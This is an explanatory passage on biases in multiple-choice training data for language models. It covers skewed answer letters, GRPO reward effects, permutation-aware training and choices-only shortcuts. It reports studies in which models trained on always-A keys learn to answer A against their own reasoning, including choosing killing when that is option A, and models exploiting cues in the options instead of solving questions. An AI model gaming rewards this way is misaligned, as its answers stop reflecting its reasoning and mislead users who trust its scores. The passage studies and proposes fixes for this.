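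The MedMCQA figures come from *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), which counted the correct answer letters for 2,816 single-answer questions in the validation set. The training set used for AlphaMed and NAVER's model comes from the same examinations and may be similarly uneven. The figures for PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, come from *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), which states that models learn to favour the more frequent positions during fine-tuning. A model that always answered C would get 37.8 per cent of the PMC-VQA training questions right. The test set is skewed the same way, so this habit would also raise the model's test score.

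Language models wrote the questions in *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a set on traditional Vietnamese medicine, and the key is B in half of them. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models commonly place correct answers unevenly when they write questions, and larger models don't reliably do better. Developers who use models to generate their own training questions therefore have particular reason to check the keys. Skew is easy to avoid. The developers of MedAraBench, an Arabic medical test, balanced the positions, and each of A to D is the key about 24 per cent of the time. These counts all come from medical questions, so they don't show how uneven the keys are in legal or science training sets.

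### How training rewards a favourite letter

Suppose C is the correct answer to 30 per cent of the questions in a four-option training set, and the other correct answers are evenly divided among the remaining letters. A model that always answers C is rewarded 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one that guesses uniformly. If the model starts by guessing uniformly, a rollout that answers C has an average advantage of about +0.12 in a large GRPO group, and a rollout with any other letter has one of about −0.04. The push towards C is weak, but it is consistent across the training set as a whole, so it doesn't average out the way the effects of lucky guesses do.

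The skew in real datasets is too small to make a capable model always answer with one letter. On questions a model gets right 60 per cent of the time, always answering A at MedMCQA's rate of 33.7 per cent would have an average advantage of −0.54. The skew is more useful as a tie-breaker. If the model has narrowed a question down to A and D, A is correct about 65 per cent of the time, provided that the correct answer's position is unrelated to the content. Training could therefore teach a model to solve the questions it can and prefer A when it is unsure.

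Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested the most extreme skew in answer position, where the correct answer is always A. They turned school-level mathematics problems into 1,266 four-option questions and trained models with GRPO on either this skewed version or one with the correct answer's position shuffled. Every rewarded answer was correct in both versions. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

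After training on the skewed version, in which answering A always earned full reward, Llama-3.1-8B chose A on 94 per cent of the test questions and got 31 per cent right. The copy trained on shuffled questions chose A 26 per cent of the time and got 82 per cent right. After the same skewed training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, which is close to chance. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems instead of always answering A. Some of the models that learned to favour A still worked out the right number in their reasoning and then answered A.

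The model also favoured A outside mathematics. On 50 MMLU questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after training on shuffled questions. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B.

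A further 200 training steps on shuffled questions only partly repaired some models. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 per cent of the MMLU questions, and the model chose killing in 70 per cent of samples when that was option A. A developer who checked only mathematics scores after retraining could miss this preference for A.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the models learned to choose the letter A or the first option, because A was always first. The training also began with a stage in which models gave only a letter, which may have made the habit easier to learn than in training that requires reasoning from the start.

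Training can also create a preference for some letters by leaving others out. Guo and colleagues trained models on two-option questions, which never used the letters C to J. These models then chose A and B too often on a ten-option test whose correct answers were spread evenly over A to J. On the same test, the models trained on ten-option questions spread their choices almost evenly, and the untrained models fell in between.

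### What shuffling can and can't do

Shuffling the options removes any gain from favouring one letter. If each of four letters is correct a quarter of the time, always answering C scores 25 per cent, the same as random guessing. A developer can shuffle once before training or reshuffle each time a question comes up. A single shuffle balances the letters across the whole set, but each question keeps the same correct letter, which a model can still memorise unless the options are reshuffled each time.

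A program that reorders the options has to keep "None of the above" at the end of the list. It also has to update the letters in an option such as "both A and C", which otherwise becomes wrong when the other options move.

When the options are shuffled, a model that answers A whenever it is unsure earns the same reward, on average, as one that picks at random. If all eight rollouts for a question answer A, GRPO can't correct the habit on that question, since their rewards are equal.

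### Permutation-aware GRPO

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, address this by comparing responses across different orders of the same question. Take a four-option version of the pregnancy question, with ampicillin, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin as A to D. One training step has five parts:

1. **Reorder.** The program creates five versions of the question, with the options in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. The first four put every drug in every position once. In those four, each drug usually comes just before the same neighbour, so the fifth reverses the list to break that pattern.
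2. **Sample.** The model generates eight responses to each version, 40 in all.
3. **Map letters to content.** The program converts each letter back to the drug it stood for in that version. An answer of A means ampicillin in the first version and nitrofurantoin in the fourth.
4. **Reward.** A response earns +1 for the right drug and −1 for a wrong one. It earns another +1 if it chose the most common drug among all 40 responses, and −1 if it didn't. If two drugs tie for most common, every response gets −1. There are also small rewards for length and format.
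5. **Compare.** The program calculates each advantage from the mean and standard deviation of all 40 rewards, not just the eight from the same version.

If the model always answers A, it learns nothing under ordinary GRPO, because its eight responses to each version are identical. Under the permutation-aware method, A is nitrofurantoin in 16 of the 40 responses and each other drug in eight. Nitrofurantoin is both the correct answer and the most common one, so those 16 responses earn +2 and the others −2, ignoring length and format. The advantages are +1.22 and −0.82, so the model becomes more likely to answer A when A is nitrofurantoin and less likely when it isn't.

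The consistency reward favors the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the original list had nitrofurantoin second and doxycycline last. A model that always answered A would then choose doxycycline 16 times and nitrofurantoin eight times. Nitrofurantoin would earn +1 for correctness and −1 for consistency, and doxycycline would earn the reverse. Both total zero, which is above the group's average, so training would reinforce a drug that physicians avoid in pregnancy as strongly as the right one. The two rewards cancel in this way on all questions where the model's most common choice is wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

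### Results on graduate science questions

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained three models on MMLU's training questions and tested them on several question sets, including GPQA. Each model answered every question with the answer choices in all 24 possible orders. In the table below, accuracy is the average over those orders, and consistency is the share of orders in which a model gave its most common answer. The last column shows how often that answer was right.

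| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Most common answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.3 | 40.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 29.5 | 55.6 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permutation-aware | 32.1 | 57.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 32.5 | 48.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 40.4 | 63.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, permutation-aware | 42.3 | 72.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 40.4 | 59.9 | 46.7 |
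| Qwen3-32B, GRPO | 53.2 | 74.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, permutation-aware | 54.1 | 75.1 | 61.2 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the rise in consistency. It added 14 to 16 points for each model, while the permutation-aware method added another 9.2 for Qwen3-8B and less than 2 for the others. However, ordinary GRPO also trained on the reordered questions, treating each version as a separate question, and there is no comparison with GRPO trained on questions in a fixed order. The choice of training questions also favoured a rise in consistency, since Zheng, Yuan and colleagues kept only those on which Llama-3.1-8B's answer changed with the order.

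The figures for the untrained Llama also come from direct answers, while those for the permutation-aware version come from answers after reasoning. Permutation-aware training raised consistency from 53.9 to 57.2 per cent when both models reasoned first, and from 40.0 to 54.1 per cent when both answered directly. If the ordinary GRPO model also reasoned before answering, as seems likely, much of its apparent gain came from reasoning rather than training.

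A more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. Qwen3-8B gained 9.2 points of consistency over ordinary GRPO but only 1.9 points of accuracy. A supervised method that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used for comparison raised Qwen3-8B's consistency from 48.2 to 68.7 per cent, but its accuracy, averaged over all orders of the options, only went from 32.5 to 32.7 per cent. The answer it chose most often for a question across those orders was right 46.6 per cent of the time, up from 30.4.

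The spread in accuracy across positions of the correct answer is a more direct measure of letter preference. For Llama on GPQA, it fell from 5.6 points in the untrained model to 4.2 with ordinary GRPO and 1.2 with the permutation-aware method. The permutation-aware method therefore removed most of the preference left after ordinary GRPO, even though consistency hardly rose. The remaining inconsistency was probably due to uncertainty. Llama's accuracy was only seven points above chance, and a model that can't work out the answer can choose different answers when the options are reordered without favouring any letter.

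Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tested letters and positions separately on the trained Llama. On GPQA, its consistency was 67.2 per cent when only the letters changed and 65.0 when only the positions did. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the figures were 95.6 and 91.9. Position therefore mattered slightly more than letters, the reverse of what Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found in 2023. The difference was much larger when the model judged which of two responses was better. On one such test, consistency was 79.0 per cent with changed letters and 45.5 with changed positions. Without the same tests on the untrained model, we can't tell whether training removed more of the letter bias or there was less of it to begin with.

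The letter test also gives the clearest example of consistent error. On GPQA with changed letters, Llama gave its most common answer about two thirds of the time, but its accuracy was 22.0 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected by chance.

### Shuffling the options after the reasoning

Another method keeps the reasoning fixed and changes the order of the options. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops it for questions about images and videos. The model writes a reasoning trace and chooses an option. The program then shuffles the options, and the model chooses again using the same trace. If the trace supports an option by its content, the model should choose the same option both times.

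The method adds a bonus to the usual reward. The bonus is 1 if both choices are right, 0.9 if exactly one is, 0.3 if the model chooses the same wrong option twice, and 0 otherwise. With 1 point for a right first choice, a response earns 2 if both choices are right and 1.9 if only the first is, so a lucky first guess that fails after the shuffle loses just 0.1 points. The bonus makes a bigger difference when only the second choice is right, which can happen when good reasoning first ends in the wrong letter, because the response then earns 0.9 instead of nothing.

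On MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos, a model trained only on worked explanations made the same choice after the shuffle 31.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 74.6 per cent after training with the bonus. Part of the inconsistency arises because many traces end with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", and after the shuffle C is a different option. A model that follows its own trace then makes a different choice, even if it had no preference for the letter C. Some of the improvement may therefore come from traces that name the option's content instead of its letter.

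Average accuracy rose from 61.5 to 63.7 per cent over three video tests, and from 58.3 to 59.8 per cent over two mathematics tests with images. The largest gain was on MMVU, from 60.8 to 65.6 per cent, but Huang and colleagues chose the bonus sizes by comparing MMVU scores, so that gain is probably somewhat inflated. With the other bonus sizes they tried, the model scored between 62.9 and 64.5 per cent on MMVU, still above ordinary GRPO. The extra choice increased training time by only 24 per cent, because the model has to produce a new answer but not a new trace.

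## How models answer without seeing the question

Shuffling the options stops a model from exploiting their order, but their content can still reveal the correct answer, as nitrofurantoin's narrow use does in the pregnancy question. To find out how often this happens, researchers delete the stems from a question set and measure the model's choices-only accuracy.

### What counts as a high score

The method comes from research on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task should require the premise, but people wrote the hypotheses to fit assigned labels. If they often used words such as "nobody" to write contradictions, a model could learn to spot contradictions from the hypothesis alone. Researchers trained hypothesis-only models to measure how well a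 model could score by using such patterns. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) applied the same check to multiple-choice questions, using language models given only a few worked examples in the prompt.

A choices-only score is evidence that a model used the content of the options only if it exceeds chance. If some letters are correct more often than others, it must also exceed a higher baseline, the score from always giving the most common correct letter. On MedMCQA's validation questions, A is correct 33.7 per cent of the time, so a choices-only score of 34 per cent would be no evidence that the model had used the options' content. The higher baseline matters most for a model trained on questions from the same set, since it may have learned which letter is most common.

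In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions that weren't in its training data. The last column below shows their results after the standard correction for chance.

| Question set | Chance level (%) | Accuracy from options alone (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
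|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, yet the classifier did slightly better on it. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the extra machine-written distractors, which apparently differ from the original options in ways a classifier can learn. HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, is an extreme case because people wrote its correct answers and a model wrote its distractors.

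Without the fine-tuning, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23 per cent from MMLU-Pro's options alone, compared with 41 per cent with it. A low choices-only score before training therefore doesn't mean that the options contain nothing to exploit. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to exploit them too, because it also trains the model against the answer key.

MMLU and SuperGPQA both include medicine and law, but these scores are for the whole sets, and a medical or legal subset could be easier or harder to answer without seeing the question. A developer who trains on MedQA or bar questions would have to measure this on those questions directly.

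### Memory, comparison or a guessed question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the small Phi-2 on MMLU, HellaSwag and the school science set ARC. Given only the options, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. LLaMA-2 had the largest margin, 33 points on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5 per cent. Larger versions of LLaMA-2 did better than smaller ones.

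One possible explanation was that the models had seen the questions in their training data. To test this, Balepur and colleagues restored the stem but put the correct answer in all four positions, left all four blank, or removed the list, and still asked for a letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the baseline. This is stronger evidence against memory of letters than against memory of answers, because a model that remembered the wording of the correct answer but not its letter would fail all three prompts and could still recognise the answer in an ordinary list.

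A model might also judge each option on its own, for example by rejecting any that contains "not", or it might compare options, for example by picking the only even number in the list. To distinguish these possibilities, Balepur and colleagues showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. If the model accepted two options and one was correct, it scored 1/2, as if it had guessed between them. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 1/4 if it rejected every option.

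On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they judged one option at a time as true or false than when they saw all the options together, so comparing options must have helped. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, which suggests that single options contain strong clues and that long lists confused the models. Balepur and colleagues left Falcon out because it could hardly do the true-or-false task.

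The last explanation was that the model infers the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues tested this by having each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it in a separate prompt. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored about as well this way as when they chose directly from the options. The invented questions helped, since replacing them with random questions from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. But the two methods agreed only moderately on which items they got right (Cohen's κ averaged 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the models must do more than infer the question when they choose directly.

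Balepur and colleagues also read 100 of the questions that LLaMA-2 wrote for ARC. Of these, 28 had the same meaning as the original, 57 were different but answerable from the options, and 15 had no correct answer among the options. A person with access to Google then answered the invented questions. Their answers agreed with the original key for all 28 matching questions, but for only 29.3 per cent of the different ones, little better than chance. Someone who always answered the invented questions correctly would therefore score about 45 per cent against the original key, with 28 of those points coming from the matching questions.

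T5-Large, an older and smaller model with far less pretraining, was trained to choose answers from the options alone. It scored close to the most-common-letter baseline on ARC but reached 72.1 per cent on HellaSwag. So HellaSwag contains patterns that a model can learn with little knowledge of the world, while the larger models' success on ARC probably depended on prior knowledge of science.

### What reasoning adds

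None of those models wrote out its reasoning before it chose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* with 12 models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude, Command, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They drew 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the stem, and in both cases with and without reasoning first. The prompts told it to use "any strategy necessary".

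With the stem present, reasoning improved accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The introduction of the paper gives the number as 27 and the results section as 25, without explaining the difference. With the options alone, reasoning helped in 15. All the models scored well above chance without the stem, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC. Choices-only accuracy for six of the models was:

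| Model | ARC, direct answer (%) | ARC, after reasoning (%) | MMLU, direct answer (%) | MMLU, after reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

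Reasoning raises scores by between two and three points on average on each set, and only GPT-5 Mini gains much more. Setting GPT-5 Mini to reason for longer produced considerably longer traces but hardly raised its score. A model therefore seems able to extract most of what it can from the options without reasoning.

On ARC and MMLU, models did far better when they saw the question than when they saw only the options. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well from the options alone when they answered directly, so much of their ordinary score on that benchmark may come from the options. Reasoning widened the gap between the two conditions because it helped much more when models could see the question.

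Being forced to choose an answer doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy. When Balepur and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, all six models in the table stayed well above 25 per cent on both sets. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on ARC after reasoning fell from 52.9 to 48.5 per cent.

### Five strategies in the traces

To see how the models were choosing, one of the researchers read 180 choices-only traces on ARC questions, drawn equally from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3, and sorted them by strategy. A colleague labelled 20 of them independently and agreed 93 per cent of the time. They found five strategies, and a trace could use several:

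- Recalling a fact that makes one option look true whatever the question. A model picked out "need energy to survive" as a universal truth.
- Eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass.
- Noticing a property that some options share, for example that three of four resources are non-renewable.
- Guessing the missing question and answering it.
- Following a shallow cue that takes no knowledge of the subject. One trace preferred 1.5 because it was the only number containing a 5 and therefore the "messiest".

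They also recorded rare cases in which the trace did not support the answer. In one, the model wrote that a definite prediction was impossible and then chose D.

The categories overlap in practice. In one trace, a model given oil, coal, trees and aluminium sorted the options in several ways and found two candidates for the odd one out: trees, the only renewable resource, and aluminium, the only metal. It chose trees because "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" seemed the more likely exam question. Looking for the odd one out is a shortcut, but the model had to know what is renewable to identify trees as a candidate, and it needed some sense of what teachers ask to choose between the two.

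Balepur and colleagues then checked whether the guessed questions meant the same as the originals. In ARC traces that led to the right answer, 83 per cent of the guesses did, compared with 9 per cent in traces that led to a wrong one. The figures for MMLU were 77 and 13 per cent. No guess matched the original word for word, though the researchers don't rule out that the models had seen the questions before.

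Trying to guess the question didn't predict success on either set. On ARC, a trace with a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer. The paper reports that unsupported answers also predicted failure at the 5 per cent level, but its table gives p = 0.067. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. The published standard errors look too small for the sample size, so even the ARC result for shallow cues (p = 0.002) may be weaker than it appears.

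### How far to trust these traces

All of this assumes that a trace describes how the model chose. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on that assumption.

Each model's answers with and without reasoning agreed far more often than chance would produce, so reasoning didn't make the models choose answers in a completely different way. However, a model that chose an option immediately and then wrote a justification for it would show the same agreement.

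They also gave traces to GPT-5 and asked which option the model had picked. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time. This establishes that traces and answers are consistent, but many traces name their choice towards the end, so the task isn't hard. (GPT-5 could not tell from a trace whether the answer was correct.)

For the remaining check, the researchers altered the options of 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly. They duplicated the right answer, added a synonym for it, substituted nonsense or replaced it with a false statement. A model failed if it kept its answer and didn't mention the change, and no model failed. Given a proton, a neutron and two electrons as options, one model discussed the duplicate at length in its trace and suggested that "electron" might appear twice because it was the intended answer. These changes are hard to miss, though, and the check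 doesn't cover subtler cues, such as a slight difference in length or phrasing between the key and the distractors, which could influence a choice without appearing in the trace. A model could also pass by changing its answer without saying why.

The gap between 83 and 9 per cent is open to the same doubt. Suppose some cue in the wording leads a model to choose "trees", and the model then writes a question to fit. The invented question will often match the original when "trees" is the key, and rarely when it isn't. The figures would therefore look much the same whether the guessed question produced the choice or followed from it. The 2024 experiment guards against this better because its models had to answer the guessed question in a separate step. It found fewer matches. Of the answerable questions that led LLaMA-2 to the right option, 42 per cent matched the original, and none of those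 that led it to a wrong option did. Newer models may be better at guessing questions, so the percentages from the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. Balepur and colleagues call their traces "soft evidence", which seems about right.

### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) kept the question stems, which contain most of what an exam question is about, but chose a subject that models could not already know. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, with its own anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words and used it to write four-option questions in the style of the US licensing examination. The same models translated the 488 English questions into French. The correct answers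 were spread evenly over the four positions.

The tested models averaged 63.8 per cent even though they had no access to the textbooks. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions each scored 27 per cent, about what blind guessing would give, and said they had to guess because the terms were unfamiliar.

After correction for chance, the models' scores were about what they would have been if the models had known half the answers. They can't have known them, so they must have used the wording of the options, links between the stem and an option, or a general sense of how such facts usually turn out in medicine. Physicians have that general sense too, and it didn't help them. The models may have had an advantage because language models wrote the exam, and GPT-4 Turbo both helped write it and took it. An exam about the Glianorex written by people might be much harder for them. But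 many developers now train on questions that language models wrote, and the result is directly relevant to those question sets.

Griot and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3 with and without the question stems, and with and without reasoning, and read a sample of its traces. They conclude that models often relied on shallow cues, test-taking strategies and made-up facts.

The exam also tested two medical models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, one of them entirely on multiple-choice questions. Both beat their base models in English, although they could not have learned about the Glianorex from any medical text. Fine-tuning had presumably made them better at answering exam questions. They had no such advantage in French, so the skill may depend on English phrasing, or fine-tuning may have weakened their French. Both models learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

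### A flaw or partial knowledge

Researchers disagree about what choices-only success means. Chandak and colleagues argue that it exposes a basic fault in the format. Users want a model to produce an answer, but a multiple-choice test requires it to separate one right answer from several wrong ones. A model can do this from the options alone, and any above-chance accuracy obtained that way casts doubt on the ordinary score. They propose withholding the options. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that this lowered twelve models' accuracy on three medical sets by 31.3 points.

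Balepur, Desai and Rudinger reply that a student who knows part of a subject also discards false statements and thinks about what the examiner might be asking. Most of the strategies in the traces use knowledge that the question was meant to test. The researchers also point out that a model that can answer without part of the input may still use that part when it is available, as earlier work on natural language inference found.

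*BenchMarker* applies this position as a rule. It takes a majority vote of three strong models that see only the options, and counts a question as having a shortcut if the vote is right but the question guessed from the options doesn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the models answered 83 per cent of questions correctly without seeing them, but only 6 per cent counted as having a shortcut. The shortcut rate was 12 per cent for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro and 31 per cent for HellaSwag.

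The rule can err in both directions. *BenchMarker* also found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a guess that matches the original may come from memory instead of inference. When only one of four statements is true, a model can choose it without guessing the right question. That would count as a shortcut under the rule, even though it takes real knowledge. GPT-5 agreed with humans 82 per cent of the time on whether two questions matched.

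The equal rates for MMLU and MMLU-Pro are hard to reconcile with the results from Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which exploited MMLU-Pro much more than MMLU. The most likely reason is that *BenchMarker* prompts models that haven't trained on the set. These models can use only cues they have already learned, while a classifier can learn patterns in how a person or model wrote the distractors.

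For a developer choosing training questions, whether a strategy works without answer options matters more than how clever it is. Knowing that nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections still helps when there are no options, but guessing which question an examiner would attach to six antibiotics requires seeing the list.

### Whether training strengthens the habit

A high choices-only score shows that a model can often answer without the stem, but it is weak evidence of how the model answers when the stem is there. A model that gets 80 per cent right with the full question and 50 per cent with only the options could still be solving all of the 80 per cent as the examiners intended. Balepur and colleagues investigated this by reading the traces models produced for the same questions with the stem included. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and noticed patterns. They also used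 shallow cues, but mostly after solving the problem. For example, one model solved a problem about a turtle's speed, then added that some of the options were too fast to be plausible. This is reassuring, though the earlier reservation about traces applies here too.

In a small comparison, they also trained Qwen-2.5-3B either by supervised fine-tuning to give the correct answer directly, or by GRPO to reason before answering. Both versions beat chance on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA when given only the options. GRPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning was small in that setting and clearer when the model was given the whole question.

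So in this case reinforcement learning did not make the model specialize in reading options. But the result comes from a single run of one small model, and because it compares two kinds of training, it doesn't show how much either added to the choices-only skill the model already had. Supervised fine-tuning may itself teach a model to exploit the options, as Chandak and colleagues' classifier shows, so a model trained with reinforcement learning could roughly match a fine-tuned one and still have learned to exploit them.

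As with elimination, GRPO would strengthen such a habit mainly on questions that the model can't yet solve. A strategy that succeeds 41 per cent of the time, as the classifier does on MMLU-Pro, would become more common where the model's pass rate is 30 per cent and less common where it is 60 per cent, unless the model learned to use the strategy only where the cue is strong.

### Filtering out questions that models can answer blind

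One countermeasure is to show a model only the answer options and discard the questions it still gets right before training. Kimi k1.5's filter for guessable problems instead shows the model the question but has it answer without reasoning.

Filtering out questions that a model answers correctly from the options alone can discard many sound ones. A model that guesses blindly among four options gets a quarter of questions right, so filtering on a single attempt would remove a quarter of the set by chance. Requiring at least six right answers in eight attempts cuts this to about 0.4 per cent if the guesses are independent, but they often aren't. A model that always answers C when it can't see the question would get all eight right whenever C is the correct answer, so the developer needs to shuffle the options between attempts.

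Shuffling the options doesn't help if the model consistently picks an option for its content without good reason, because on some questions that option will happen to be correct every time. GPT-5's 55.7 per cent on ARC is about 41 per cent after correction for chance, and the other 15 points are due to luck. If its choices were completely stable across shuffles, about a quarter of the questions that the filter removed would have been removed because of lucky guesses.

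The filter would also remove questions that a model can answer without seeing the question only because it knows the subject. It would probably remove the pregnancy question, since recognising nitrofurantoin's narrow use takes some pharmacology. More generally, it would favour questions whose options are hard to tell apart, and remove those in which a specialised drug or an unusual legal doctrine suggests what the question is about. *BenchMarker*'s rule would keep many of these. On TruthfulQA, the filter would discard 83 per cent of the questions, and *BenchMarker*'s rule would discard 6 per cent.

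Filtering out the questions that a model gets right without seeing the stem removes one shortcut but creates another. Suppose the model picks one of four options for each question without the stem, and the developer discards every question on which the pick is right. The pick is wrong in every remaining question, so a model that learns to avoid it can guess among three options instead of four, which raises its chance of being right from 25 to 33 per cent.

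GoldenSwag's developers selected questions from HellaSwag partly to reduce the clues in the options, and prompted models do score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when they don't see the stem. Yet Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on the options, scored 93 per cent on GoldenSwag and 87 per cent on HellaSwag. Because reinforcement learning is also training, developers should check whether a filter has worked by training a classifier on the remaining options instead of prompting a model again.

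The effects of filtering have been measured on tests rather than training sets. *BenchMarker* reproduced an earlier finding that models score lower on the questions that remain after a raw choices-only filter. But when it removed only the questions that its own rule flagged, the ranking of ten models did not change, and across 12 question sets the models were about as accurate on flagged questions as on the rest (77 per cent). SuperGPQA was an exception, with 53 per cent on flagged questions and 47 per cent on the others. Flagged questions could still do harm in training despite the similar scores, because a cue that decides only a few answers can still earn reward.

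A flawed question can be repaired and still test the same knowledge. In one of Balepur and colleagues' examples, the stem asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

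For new datasets, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger also recommend writing questions in pairs that share their options but have different answers. The pregnancy question could have a partner in which the woman has a high fever and tenderness over one kidney. The correct answer would then be ceftriaxone, which physicians give for kidney infections in pregnancy. A model that sees only the options and picks the same drug both times can get at most one of the two questions right. Pairs don't prevent elimination, since ciprofloxacin and doxycycline are poor choices for both women. They also require someone to write a second stem for every question.

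## What happens when the options are withheld

Deleting the options shows what a model can do with the stem alone, whereas deleting the stem shows how much the options reveal. Questions without options are also closer to how people use these models. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, cite earlier research in which only 7.2 per cent of the tasks in a collection of real user conversations resembled multiple-choice questions.

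### Three ways to ask the same question

Researchers compare three conditions:

- Options first: the model sees the stem and the options, then reasons and chooses. This is the ordinary format.
- Options delayed: the model reasons from the stem alone, then sees the options and chooses.
- No options: the model writes its own answer, and a program or another model compares it with the key.

A model that has seen only the stem of the pregnancy question might conclude that the woman needs cephalexin, which would also be a suitable treatment. If it never sees the options, a grader that compares its answer with the key marks it wrong. If it sees the options later, it finds that cephalexin isn't listed and has to choose again, so it may still end up with nitrofurantoin. A model that sees the options first may never think of cephalexin, because it can start by ruling out ciprofloxacin and doxycycline.

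The difference between options-first and options-delayed accuracy measures how much a model gains from seeing the options while it reasons. The difference between options-delayed and no-options accuracy measures how much it gains from seeing them after it has reached an answer, when it can still pick the nearest option or guess if none fits.

Two problems can also lower the no-options score and make a model look more dependent on options than it is. A strict grader can reject a correct answer for its wording or rounding, which can't happen when the answer is a letter. And some stems, such as "Which of the following is true?", have no definite answer without their options.

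### Twenty-seven models on fifteen question sets

Raman and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3. Eleven were reasoning models, which always write out their reasoning before they answer. The 15 question sets included MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA, GPQA and several sets of mathematics problems. The researchers removed the options from the sets that were originally multiple choice. For the sets that were originally open-ended, they used versions with options added, and in most of these the distractors were wrong answers that 60 open-source models had given.

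They define exploitation as the accuracy a model gains from the options beyond what guessing would add:

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Here *A*<sub>MC</sub> is accuracy with the options first, *A*<sub>FT</sub> is accuracy with no options, and *k* is the number of options. The formula compares a model's multiple-choice score with the score it would get if it solved only the questions it solves without options and guessed blindly on the rest. A model that gets 60 per cent right without options should get 70 per cent with four. If it gets 90 per cent, *E* is 20 percentage points.

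Raman and colleagues found that all models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options first, and that the gap was larger for reasoning models. Blind guessing can't account for this, because it adds only 12.5 points on four-option questions for a model that is right half the time without options. Nearly every model beat its guessing-adjusted score.

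Exploitation wasn't related to size among the reasoning models, but the measure has a ceiling that makes strong models hard to compare. Without options, o3 got 77.34 per cent of the questions right. Even if it answered every question correctly with four options, its exploitation would be only 17 points, so a low figure for o3 would be weak evidence of how much it uses the options.
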